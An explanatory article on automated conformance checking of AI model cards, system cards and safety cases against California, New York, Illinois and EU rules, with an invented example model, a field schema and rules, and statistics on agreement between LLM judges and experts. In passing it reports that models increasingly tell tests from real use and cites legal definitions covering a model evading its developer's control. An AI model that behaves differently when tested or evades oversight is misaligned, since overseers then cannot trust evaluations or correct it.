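# Automated conformance checking of model cards, system cards and safety cases

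## What are model cards, system cards and safety cases, and what does it mean to check one?

Model cards, system cards and safety cases are documents that AI developers write about their models. A model card briefly describes one model's purpose, training data, test results and limitations. A system card is a longer report that a developer publishes with a major release, covering the safety tests and safeguards of the model as people will use it. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Automated conformance checking uses software to check whether such a document meets the requirements of a law, a standard or the developer's own policy. Some of this software applies fixed rules. Much of the rest uses large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to read and grade passages.

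Laws now require some of these documents, and they have grown longer than most readers are willing to read. The system card for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 runs to 319 pages, and the reviewer who gave that figure in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* admitted to skipping parts. Checking the documents with software is an obvious remedy, but a "pass" could mean that a card has a heading on biological risk or that the model it describes is safe. A program that finds the heading has not shown that the model is safe.

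### One model, three documents

Take an invented chat model, Osprey-2. Its model card might include these lines:

- Intended use: writing, research and coding help for adults. Not for medical diagnosis.
- Training data: public web pages and licensed books, up to December 2025.
- Safety testing: the model scored 12% on a biology misuse test, below our 20% threshold.
- Limits: less accurate in languages other than English.

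(A biology misuse test sets the model tasks that would help someone make a biological weapon, so a low score is the reassuring one.)

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), in response to failures discovered only after companies had put models to use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, and documentation at the time gave buyers little warning of such failures. The proposed card was a record of one or two pages with nine sections, including intended use, metrics, training data and ethical considerations, and it gave test results for separate groups of people. Mitchell and colleagues deliberately kept the format loose. They said their list of sections was not exhaustive, let card writers tailor it, and accepted that details of the training data might be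 impossible to give. Almost any card would conform to such a template, so anyone who wants to check conformance must first decide which sections to require. Later researchers made cards machine-readable, according to *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for software that writes model cards.

Osprey-2's system card would report how many questions the biology test had, which version of the model took it, and whether the testers let the model search the web. It would also describe the parts of the product around the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous biology requests, and explain the decision to release. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) at Meta proposed "System Cards" in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* as an overview of a system's components and how they interact. OpenAI was using the term for its image generators at about the same time, and its *DALL·E 3 System Card*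 credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration. System cards now cover much more than either proposal did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, covers seven areas, from cyberattack skills to the welfare of the model itself. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its models together, so a checker who finds an item missing from the system card has to consider whether it belongs in a risk report instead.

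The 20% threshold would normally come from a fourth document, the safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. A framework applies to all of a company's frontier models (the most capable kind), whereas a safety case is about one system.

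For Osprey-2, a very small safety case could consist of three claims:

1. Osprey-2, as released in the company's app, does not pose an unacceptable risk of helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. A model that scores below 20% on the biology misuse test cannot give such a person meaningful help.
3. Osprey-2 scores below 20% on that test.

Claims 2 and 3 together support claim 1. The evidence for claim 3 is the test report with its 12%. The evidence for claim 2 might be a record of how biologists chose the threshold. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a similar case, which they call an inability argument because it holds that the system is safe if it lacks the skill to do serious harm. They insist that a safety case must justify the framework's thresholds, as claim 2 does, as well as show that the developer followed the framework. Kelly (2011) writes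 in *Introduction to Safety Cases* that "Argument without Evidence is unfounded" and "Evidence without Argument is unexplained".

Safety cases are much older than AI model cards. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces them in Britain to the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site. Parliament then passed the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, revised in 1965, which set up a licensing scheme and a duty to produce a safety case. On the railways, the Clapham accident of 1988 and then privatisation led to the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994. Air traffic services also use safety cases, but regulators certify aircraft without requiring one, and flying still has an extremely low accident rate.

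This history reflects a shift from prescriptive to goal-based regulation. Under prescriptive rules, a manufacturer claimed safety by meeting the regulator's list of technical requirements. Under goal-based rules, the regulator sets the goal and the manufacturer chooses how to show that it has reached it. This suits a fast-moving technology but makes checking harder, since every argument is different and there is no list to judge it by. Sujan and colleagues found that many industries had poorly defined criteria for accepting a safety case, and that nobody had shown empirically that regulation works better with safety cases than without them. In older industries, a safety case grows with the system from design to retirement, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI developers tend to argue from tests on a finished model. Osprey-2's three claims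 have this weakness because they don't cover choices made during training, such as whether the company limited what the model learned about pathogens. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision.

### Conformance and compliance

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines conformity assessment as a "demonstration that specified requirements" are met, whether they concern a product, a process, a system, a person or an organisation. When the requirements concern a document, conformance means that the document meets them, while compliance means that the developer or the system meets the law.

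A card can conform even when its developer has broken the law. Suppose a law obliges developers to test for biological misuse and to publish the result with a threshold. Osprey-2's card includes both, so it conforms even if the company broke the law by never running the test and making up the 12%. The reverse can also happen, when a careful developer runs every test but forgets to publish one of them. A draft standard from ISO/IEC, the joint programme of two international standards bodies, states that conformity assessment can give assurance about legal compliance, which is fair as long as assurance isn't taken as proof. Makers of checking tools often use the words more loosely. Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026), whose tool *PASTA* grades descriptions of AI systems against several laws, describe compliance work as verifying conformance to legal and ethical standards, including non-binding guidelines.

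### Five checks on one sentence

A reader can ask five different questions about a claim such as "The model scored 12% on a biology misuse test, below our 20% threshold," and each requires different information to answer.

| Check | Question | What the checker needs besides the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Does the card give a result and a threshold for biological misuse? | A list of required items and their format |
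| Consistency | Do the figures agree with each other and with related documents? | The rest of the card, the system card, the safety framework, the safety case |
| Fulfilment | Does the sentence satisfy the rule that calls for it? | The rule, and a view of how much it demands |
| Truth | Did the model really score 12%? | The test records, or the model and the test |
| Sufficiency | If it did, is the model safe enough to release? | Knowledge of what the test measures and how harm could come about |

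A few lines of code can do the presence check if the card has a predictable layout. But the same code would pass a card that says "the model scored 95%, below our 20% threshold", because both numbers are there. Catching this error takes a consistency check, which here means comparing the two numbers.

Most consistency checks are harder, because the checker has to determine whether two passages are about the same thing. In its summary of findings on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that all the evaluations "in this section" ran on the final version of the model. Two pages later it explained that several biology scores came from an earlier version without the safeguards, because the tests tended to provoke refusals that would have lowered the scores. These statements contradict each other only if "this section" includes the biology results. The same card also gives two sets of results for a virology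 test that Anthropic had updated. Claude Mythos 5 beats Claude Opus 5 by 0.59 to 0.55 on the new version of the test and loses by 0.56 to 0.59 on the old one. A program that compared these figures with those in an earlier card could easily report the change of test as an error.

Whether a sentence fulfils a rule depends on the rule's wording. Osprey-2's sentence fulfils a rule that says "state the result of a misuse test", but not one that says "describe the testing in enough detail for an outside expert to assess it", because the sentence doesn't even name the test. Other rules fall between these two and use words like "adequate" or "summary", and two competent lawyers might disagree about whether the sentence fulfils them. Even then, the checker needs no information about Osprey-2 beyond what its developer wrote.

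Checking whether a card's claims are true requires evidence from outside the card. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, then revised the model's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, on 22 September because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Readers can't tell from the numbers alone that a run was misconfigured. In the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic first wrote that it had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark. It later corrected the card to say that the training data had also come from the public test set, and replaced a chart of scores on that test set with scores from a semi-private set on which it had not trained. Readers of the first version could not have learned from the card what the company had trained on. To check Osprey-2's 12%, somebody needs the records of the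 test run, or access to the same version of the model and a copy of the test.

Even if the 12% is true, it may support very little. If Osprey-2 scored low because it refused to answer, a user who gets round the refusals might find all the knowledge intact. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so behaviour in a test is a weaker guide than it was. The test itself may also be a poor measure, in which case a score under the threshold is weak evidence of safety. On a test that asks for DNA designs that evade the screening of gene synthesis companies, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, well under the level that Anthropic had set for even "low concern". Yet Anthropic doubts that the test is a meaningful proxy for designs that would work, because its automatic grading may reject valid approaches and pass some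 that would yield no functioning virus.

The choice of 20% also needs a justification. In their illustrative case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a one-in-ten-million or greater chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. No calculation leads from a score of 12% on a set of biology questions to a probability like that, so somebody has to argue the connection from knowledge of who might attempt an attack, what stops them now, and how far a model could remove those obstacles. This argument is claim 2 of Osprey-2's safety case, and the model card contains none of it.

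### LLM judges and how to measure their agreement with people

A deterministic check applies fixed rules and always gives the same answer on the same input. It can check whether required items are present and whether the arithmetic is correct. For a question such as "is this description detailed enough?", toolmakers use an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade a document against stated criteria. The prompt contains the passage, the rule and usually a scale, and the model returns a grade and often a reason. In the tool that Yang and colleagues built, the user fills in a model card, the software splits each law into short pieces and discards unrelated pairings of legal and model card text, and a language model scores the remaining pairings for relevance and for violation. Checking against the five laws takes under two minutes and costs about $3. An LLM judge may grade the same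 passage differently on a second run or after a small change to the prompt. It also has access only to the text, so it would grade Osprey-2 without verifying the 12% figure.

Researchers usually test such a judge by comparing its grades with those of experts, and the choice of measure matters. Suppose an expert and a judge each pass 90 cards out of 100 and agree on 86. If each had passed 90% of cards at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. The kappa family of measures corrects for this chance agreement. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), which here is (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Cohen's kappa is for two judges, Fleiss' kappa is for more, and weighted versions give partial credit for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but is calculated from disagreement, as 1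 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance), and it can handle missing grades and different kinds of scale. When the grades are points on a scale, researchers often report a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which is 1 when the judge and experts put the items in the same order, and the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between their grades. Yang and colleagues found rank correlations with experts of 0.63 for violation and 0.76 for relevance, with 87 to 94% of grades within one point. Reporting both kinds of figure is useful because a judge that graded every card exactly one point too high would have a perfect rank correlation but a mean absolute error of one point. It would also produce false passes, which are approvals of documents that should have failed, wherever the extra point lifted a grade over the pass mark.

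## What must these documents say by law, and how testable is each requirement?

An LLM judge's accuracy in grading a passage depends partly on how lawmakers worded the rule. For the most capable models, the rules come mainly from California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. Some requirements are as simple as giving a release date, while others depend on how someone interprets words like "appropriate". The three state laws also leave much of the content to developers, who must write their own safety rules and follow them.

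### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026, and New York and Illinois copied most of its text. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It has heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

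The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition does not cover bias or bad medical advice.

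A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying mitigations based on the results
4. reviewing the assessments, and whether the mitigations are adequate, when deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house
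5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. revisiting and updating the framework
7. securing unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing itself internally so that all of this happens
10. managing catastrophic risk from in-house use, including the risk that a model gets round its oversight

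The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

Item 4 requires the developer to describe how it reviews whether its mitigations are adequate, but no part of SB 53 requires it to have adequate mitigations. A framework stating that the chief scientist reviews the mitigations before each release would address the item, even if the chief scientist approved everything.

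The second document is a transparency report, due before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include seven facts: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the kinds of output (such as text or images), the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to fulfil their framework. A system card or model card that contains all this counts as the report, so a checker may have to find the seven facts in a 300-page document.

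Suppose the developer of Osprey-2, the invented chat model, is large enough for all these duties to apply. The four lines of its model card cover two of the seven facts, the intended uses and the restrictions. A program that searched for the word "languages" might wrongly record a third, because the card mentions lower accuracy in languages other than English but never lists the languages the model supports. This would be a false pass on the simplest kind of check.

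According to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025), SB 53 specifies no standards or methods but requires developers to follow the ones they set out in their frameworks. If Osprey-2's developer promises in its framework to run a biology test of at least 200 questions, releasing the model after 50 questions breaks the law. If the developer promises only "appropriate testing", 50 questions might be enough.

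The law also bans materially false or misleading statements. The ban covers any frontier developer's statements about catastrophic risk and its management, and large developers' statements about following their framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If the company made up Osprey-2's 12%, it has almost certainly broken the law, but if a technician misconfigured the test and nobody could reasonably have noticed, it probably hasn't. Proving a violation therefore takes evidence of what people at the company knew, as well as proof that the number is false.

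Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Software can check whether a report met its deadline, but it needs the discovery date, which is in the company's own records. A developer may be able to follow a designated federal reporting rule instead, in which case the checker needs a record of which rule the developer chose.

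A large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so one that publishes no transparency report breaks the law without risking this fine.

Some of the relevant material isn't public. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from in-house use, normally every three months, which are exempt from the state's public records law. A tool that reads only published documents can't be used to check whether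 these summaries exist. It also needs to record "lawfully redacted" separately from "missing".

### What New York and Illinois changed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite much of it. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law and repeats its ten framework topics and transparency report items almost word for word. Companies that only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency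 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. The difference could matter to a checker, because one sentence on each topic might satisfy California's statute but not New York's, which doesn't define what counts as detail.

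New York also shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe one has. Fines rise to as much as $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can make rules and consider further publication requirements, so New York's requirements could become much more specific without a new statute. Large developers must file a statement of their names, addresses, owners and contact people with this office, and each day without a current one can cost them $1,000. A program could check nearly all of that statement for completeness.

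Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, became law in July 2026. It largely follows the other two laws, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the same maximum fines as New York's. Only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted copies of the published documents and must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the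 audit report.

The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift here from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. This is true of the processes, since an Illinois auditor can find out whether Osprey-2's developer really ran the biology test, which nobody can learn from the card. But the auditor checks compliance with the Act's own requirements, and the Act lets the developer choose the 20% threshold, so an auditor could report full compliance without deciding whether 20% was sensible. A California State Assembly bill analysis describes a draft of SB 53 that required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law doesn't require them.

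Illinois added a requirement that large developers provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". The Act doesn't define the format or name any fields. One company could publish a table with separate columns for the test, model version, score and threshold, while another could put four paragraphs of prose into a file that a computer can open. Both could argue that they had complied, but only the table would let a simple program compare 12% with 20%.

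### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets separate documentation duties for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in biometrics, and for general-purpose AI models like those behind chatbots. Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must draw up technical documentation before putting the system on the market. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. It begins with basic facts such as the intended purpose, the provider's name, the version and its relation to earlier versions, and how the system interacts with other hardware and software. Later items include test logs, test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and an explanation of why the performance metrics suit the system. Software could check that a report has a date and a signature, but someone who understands how the system will be used would have to judge whether the metrics are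 appropriate.

The documentation must also demonstrate that the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and give authorities the information they need to assess this, in a clear and comprehensive form. This is much more demanding than California's requirement. A document can list every item in Annex IV and still fail to demonstrate compliance, just as a safety case can contain plenty of evidence without making an argument.

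These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It also requires the Commission to produce a simplified documentation form for smaller companies, which certification bodies must accept, and lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation in a machine-readable format when they need it for their work. Both provisions would make checking by software easier, but neither changes what counts as compliance.

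Article 53's duties for providers of general-purpose models already apply. Providers must draw up technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and keep it up to date (*Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) sets the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output types, and licence. The documentation for models with "systemic risk", the most capable class, must include further information on evaluation and adversarial testing.

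Providers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. A tool that compares a public system card with Annex XI may therefore report dozens of missing items that the developer has lawfully kept in a file for regulators.

A second set of documents goes to companies that build products on the model. According to the law firm Steptoe in *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), they must contain at least the items in Annex XII and give those companies a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. So the checker must determine the model's licence and whether it has systemic risk before it can identify missing items.

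In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they meet these duties. Its transparency chapter covers Annex XII and the part of Annex XI that applies to all models, and includes a Model Documentation Form. The form is easier to check against than the law because it shows who is entitled to each item (the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies), requires the number of parameters to at least two significant figures, and recommends lengths for some written answers. A program can verify all of this without any built-in knowledge of AI, though an answer of the recommended length may still contain no useful information.

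The Code's safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Its main document is the Safety and Security Model Report, which the developer sends to the AI Office. The report must describe the model, how the developer intends it to behave, and how the developer assessed and mitigated its risks. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), by GovAI's Alan Chan, examines the commitment to describe intended behavior. Above all, the developer must justify its conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable, including its safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which makes the report close to a safety case. For Osprey-2, the developer would have to defend the 20% threshold as well as report the 12%.

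The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, which the website Tech Jacks Solutions lists among the unchanged dates. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| EU documentation for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
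| California: all SB 53 duties described above | January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois: transparency reports and incident reports | 1 January 2027 |
| EU documentation for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Illinois: safety frameworks and yearly audits | 1 January 2028 |
| EU documentation for high-risk AI in products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

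Illinois will require summaries of assessments under a framework a year before it requires the framework. The gap probably won't matter, since California already requires the same companies to have one. Differences between the EU and the states are larger. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so a model can need a model report in the EU but nothing in California. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, observes that seemingly minor disagreements over definitions and scope have held up legislation. Differences between laws also mean that a checking tool needs a separate set of rules for each jurisdiction, updated whenever the legislature amends its law.

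### Ten requirements and the checks they call for

The table sorts ten requirements by the checks needed to confirm that a developer has met them. Lawyers might classify one or two differently.

| Requirement | Presence | Consistency | Fulfilment | Truth | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the release date (SB 53) | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| State the supported languages (SB 53) | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
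| State the number of parameters (Annex XI) | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| Provide summaries in a machine-readable format (SB 315) | ✓ | | | | |
| Summarise the results of catastrophic risk assessments (SB 53) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Describe "in detail" how the developer handles risk thresholds (RAISE Act) | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Give downstream companies a "good understanding" of the model (Article 53) | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
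| Follow the developer's own safety framework (SB 53) | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk (SB 53) | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Demonstrate that a high-risk system complies (Article 11) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Eight of the ten requirements call for a presence check, which is the easiest kind to automate. The requirement for a machine-readable format needs only that check. The other nine call for a truth check, and some are much harder to check than others. Anyone can confirm a release date from the news. Testing a list of supported languages takes an afternoon with the model, and the tester has to decide how well the model must handle a language for it to count as "supported", because SB 53 doesn't say. Outsiders can't verify the number of parameters unless the developer has released the weights.

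Only one requirement in the table, under European law, concerns whether a model is safe enough. None of the state requirements obliges a developer to show this. A developer could voluntarily take on that obligation if its own framework, which it has a duty to follow, promises a safety case before each release.

A few words cause the difficulty in the fulfilment column. Annex XI requires its information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a short answer on training data might be acceptable for a small translation model but not for Osprey-2. To apply this wording, a checker must judge how risky the model is, and its main source for that judgement may be the document it is grading.

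The Omnibus requires a company to supply documentation "sufficient to assess compliance" when another company takes over and modifies its high-risk system. How much is sufficient depends on the assessor. An experienced assessor with access to the system might manage with ten pages, while one working from the documents alone might need several hundred. Unless the prompt specifies the assessor, an LLM judge's verdict on sufficiency will rest on an assumption about who that is.

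Requirements tied to the "state of the art" also change over time. Under the Omnibus, suppliers of AI components must agree to give the makers of high-risk systems information and help based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". As practice improves, the same wording can be good enough one year and fall short the next. A language model's knowledge stops at the end of its training, so a model judging these documents without up-to-date reference material would tend to apply an old standard, which will usually be more lenient.

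Two people who disagree about a release date can look it up, but they may both be reasonable if they disagree about whether a description is appropriate. If a tool's result matches one person's judgment, that doesn't show the other person is wrong. Regulators could settle some of these disputes with guidance or worked examples, and courts will settle others, but SB 53 has applied for less than a year.

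### How precise should the rules be?

Lawmakers could remove much of this difficulty by writing narrower rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) count the level of detail in safety frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They say policymakers risk entrenching policies that don't work if they act too early, and leaving society exposed to serious risks if they wait for evidence. SB 53 addresses this by trusting companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and by letting government bodies verify the claims. One of the report's thirteen writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports.

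Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thinks this puts too much trust in companies. Its paper *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls the law a good first step on transparency but objects that it has no way to verify that companies keep their commitments and no standards for the quality of those commitments. A company that identified a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use would have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the group accepts that developers have deep technical expertise but argues that they should not set safety standards alone.

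Lawmakers in California and New York seem to have wanted more uniformity than they enacted. SB 53's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul promised frameworks with "standardized criteria". Both states standardised only the list of topics. Two developers can cover all ten topics and still use different tests, thresholds and definitions of a serious risk, so a reader can't compare them.

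SB 53 also gives developers a reason to be vague. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, and a specific promise is easier to break than a general one, with breaches that outsiders can detect more easily. A cautious lawyer at Osprey-2's developer would want to replace "at least 200 questions" with "appropriate testing". New York's "in detail" requirement gives developers a reason to be specific, but how strong a reason will depend on the new office's rules and on what the Attorney General is willing to take to court.

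The main argument against precise legal requirements is that tests change quickly. When Anthropic updated its virology test, the order of two of its models reversed. A statute that set a pass mark on the old version would have locked in a test that the developer had since replaced, and statutes take far longer to amend than tests. Precise rules can also require the wrong thing, and a company that has met one may feel little need to look for dangers that the rule left out.

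The EU tried to avoid this by keeping the law general and leaving the detail to technical standards, which experts can revise more easily. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the standards' purpose as making it easier to turn legal requirements into concrete processes and workflows. But the standards weren't ready in time, which is partly why the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems by a year or more.

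Lawmakers could still specify exactly what a developer must report about a test (its name and version, the version of the model, the number of questions, the score, the threshold and the date) while leaving the choice of test and threshold open. These fields would fit naturally in Illinois's machine-readable summaries. Software could then catch a missing model version, or a score on the wrong side of its threshold, in every card. A reviewer could immediately see what the developer had chosen and compare it with other companies' choices, although the fields would not show whether 20% was the right threshold for Osprey-2.

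## What can software check without interpreting the text?

If a developer reports its test results in fixed fields, a short program can check a good deal of the card without understanding any prose. The program works from a schema, which lists the fields a card must have and the values each may take, and from rules that compare one field with another. A schema for the model card of Osprey-2, the invented chat model, might look like this, with every field compulsory:

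```
model           text
version         text
release_date    date
licence         one of: proprietary, apache-2.0, mit
languages       list with at least one entry
tests           list with at least one entry, each with:
    name, test_version, model_version    text
    run_date                             date
    questions, correct                   whole numbers
    score, threshold                     numbers from 0 to 100
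```

Suppose the developer submits this card:

```
model: Osprey-2
version: 2.1
release_date: 2026-03-10
licence: open
tests:
  - name: biology misuse
    test_version: 3
    model_version: 2.0
    run_date: 2026-02-20
    questions: 200
    correct: 42
    score: 12
    threshold: 20
```

The schema check finds two faults: the card has no languages field, and "open" is not a permitted licence. Every other value has the right type and is in range, so finding further faults takes rules:

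Software can check whether each test score in a card matches the counts reported with it. It divides the number of correct answers by the number of questions and multiplies by 100. If the reported score differs from the result by more than 0.5, the software reports "score does not match the counts".

Rule 2   for each test in the card:
           if model_version differs from the card's version:
             report "tested version is not the released version"

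Rule 3   for each test in the card and each test in the system card:
           if name, test_version and model_version all match
           and the scores differ:
             report "two scores for one test"
```

Rule 1 produces a report because 42 correct answers out of 200 is 21%, not 12%. Somebody has probably swapped two digits, and the true score may be above the threshold. Rule 2 also produces a report, but this may not be a fault, since developers sometimes have good reason to test an earlier version. Anthropic did so when it ran biology tests on a model without its safeguards. If the system card gives 21% for the same test, Rule 3 reports the conflict. Rule 3 would miss the mistake if the developer had copied the wrong 12% into both documents.

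The developer can satisfy Rules 1 and 3 either by correcting the score to 21 or by changing the count to 24 and the system card's score to 12. Both versions of the card are consistent, and the fields don't show which one is true.

Other rules work the same way. A test run after the release date can't have informed the decision to release, subgroup results should add up to the total, and the licence in the card should match the licence file that comes with the weights. Rules can also check the structure of a safety case, for instance whether every claim has evidence attached. A developer who disagrees with a report can see exactly which fields caused it. But somebody still has to choose details such as the half-point allowance for rounding in Rule 1.

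### Formats for models and datasets

Few real cards have fields like these. *AI Model Cards* (Mehraj, Cao and colleagues) reviewed 90 popular cards and found that their structure was loose and varied, so a program can't rely on finding an item under a particular heading.

The nearest thing to a common schema comes from software security. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, which a company can use to check for components with known flaws. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes two formats as widely adopted. They are SPDX, a Linux Foundation format that is also an ISO/IEC standard, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both projects have added fields for AI. According to the SPDX AI Working Group, SPDX has one profile for datasets and another for models, and the model profile covers architecture, training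 data and performance metrics. ISO/IEC's draft of a new edition of the SPDX standard gives each profile its own compliance point. A third format, Croissant, standardises descriptions of datasets.

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compares SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 field by field and finds gaps in both formats. Both cover a model's name, version and licence. Only CycloneDX has a place for a hash of each model file, a short fingerprint that software calculates from the file's contents and that changes if anyone alters the file. Neither has a clear place for a digital signature or for how the developer compressed the model, which can affect its behaviour.

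SPDX's *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024) acknowledged that many AI bills of materials were incomplete or inaccurate. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes their adoption as still limited and attributes this to low awareness, immature tools, incompatible standards and the work of keeping the files up to date.

Software can fill in a bill of materials from a model's existing web page, but the results show that checking whether a field is present can mean little. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 models from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and counted the fields in the resulting CycloneDX files.

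| Field | Share of files that have it |
|---|---|
| Format name, format version, serial number | 100% |
| Description | 99.99% |
| Description with more than placeholder text | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Intended use | 0% |

Nearly every file passes a check that a description exists, but only 211 have an informative one. The fields filled in for 100% of files describe the file rather than the model, and the generator writes them automatically. They still count towards the generator's completeness score, in which the compulsory fields are together worth 20 points out of 100. The average score was 54 and the highest was 69.

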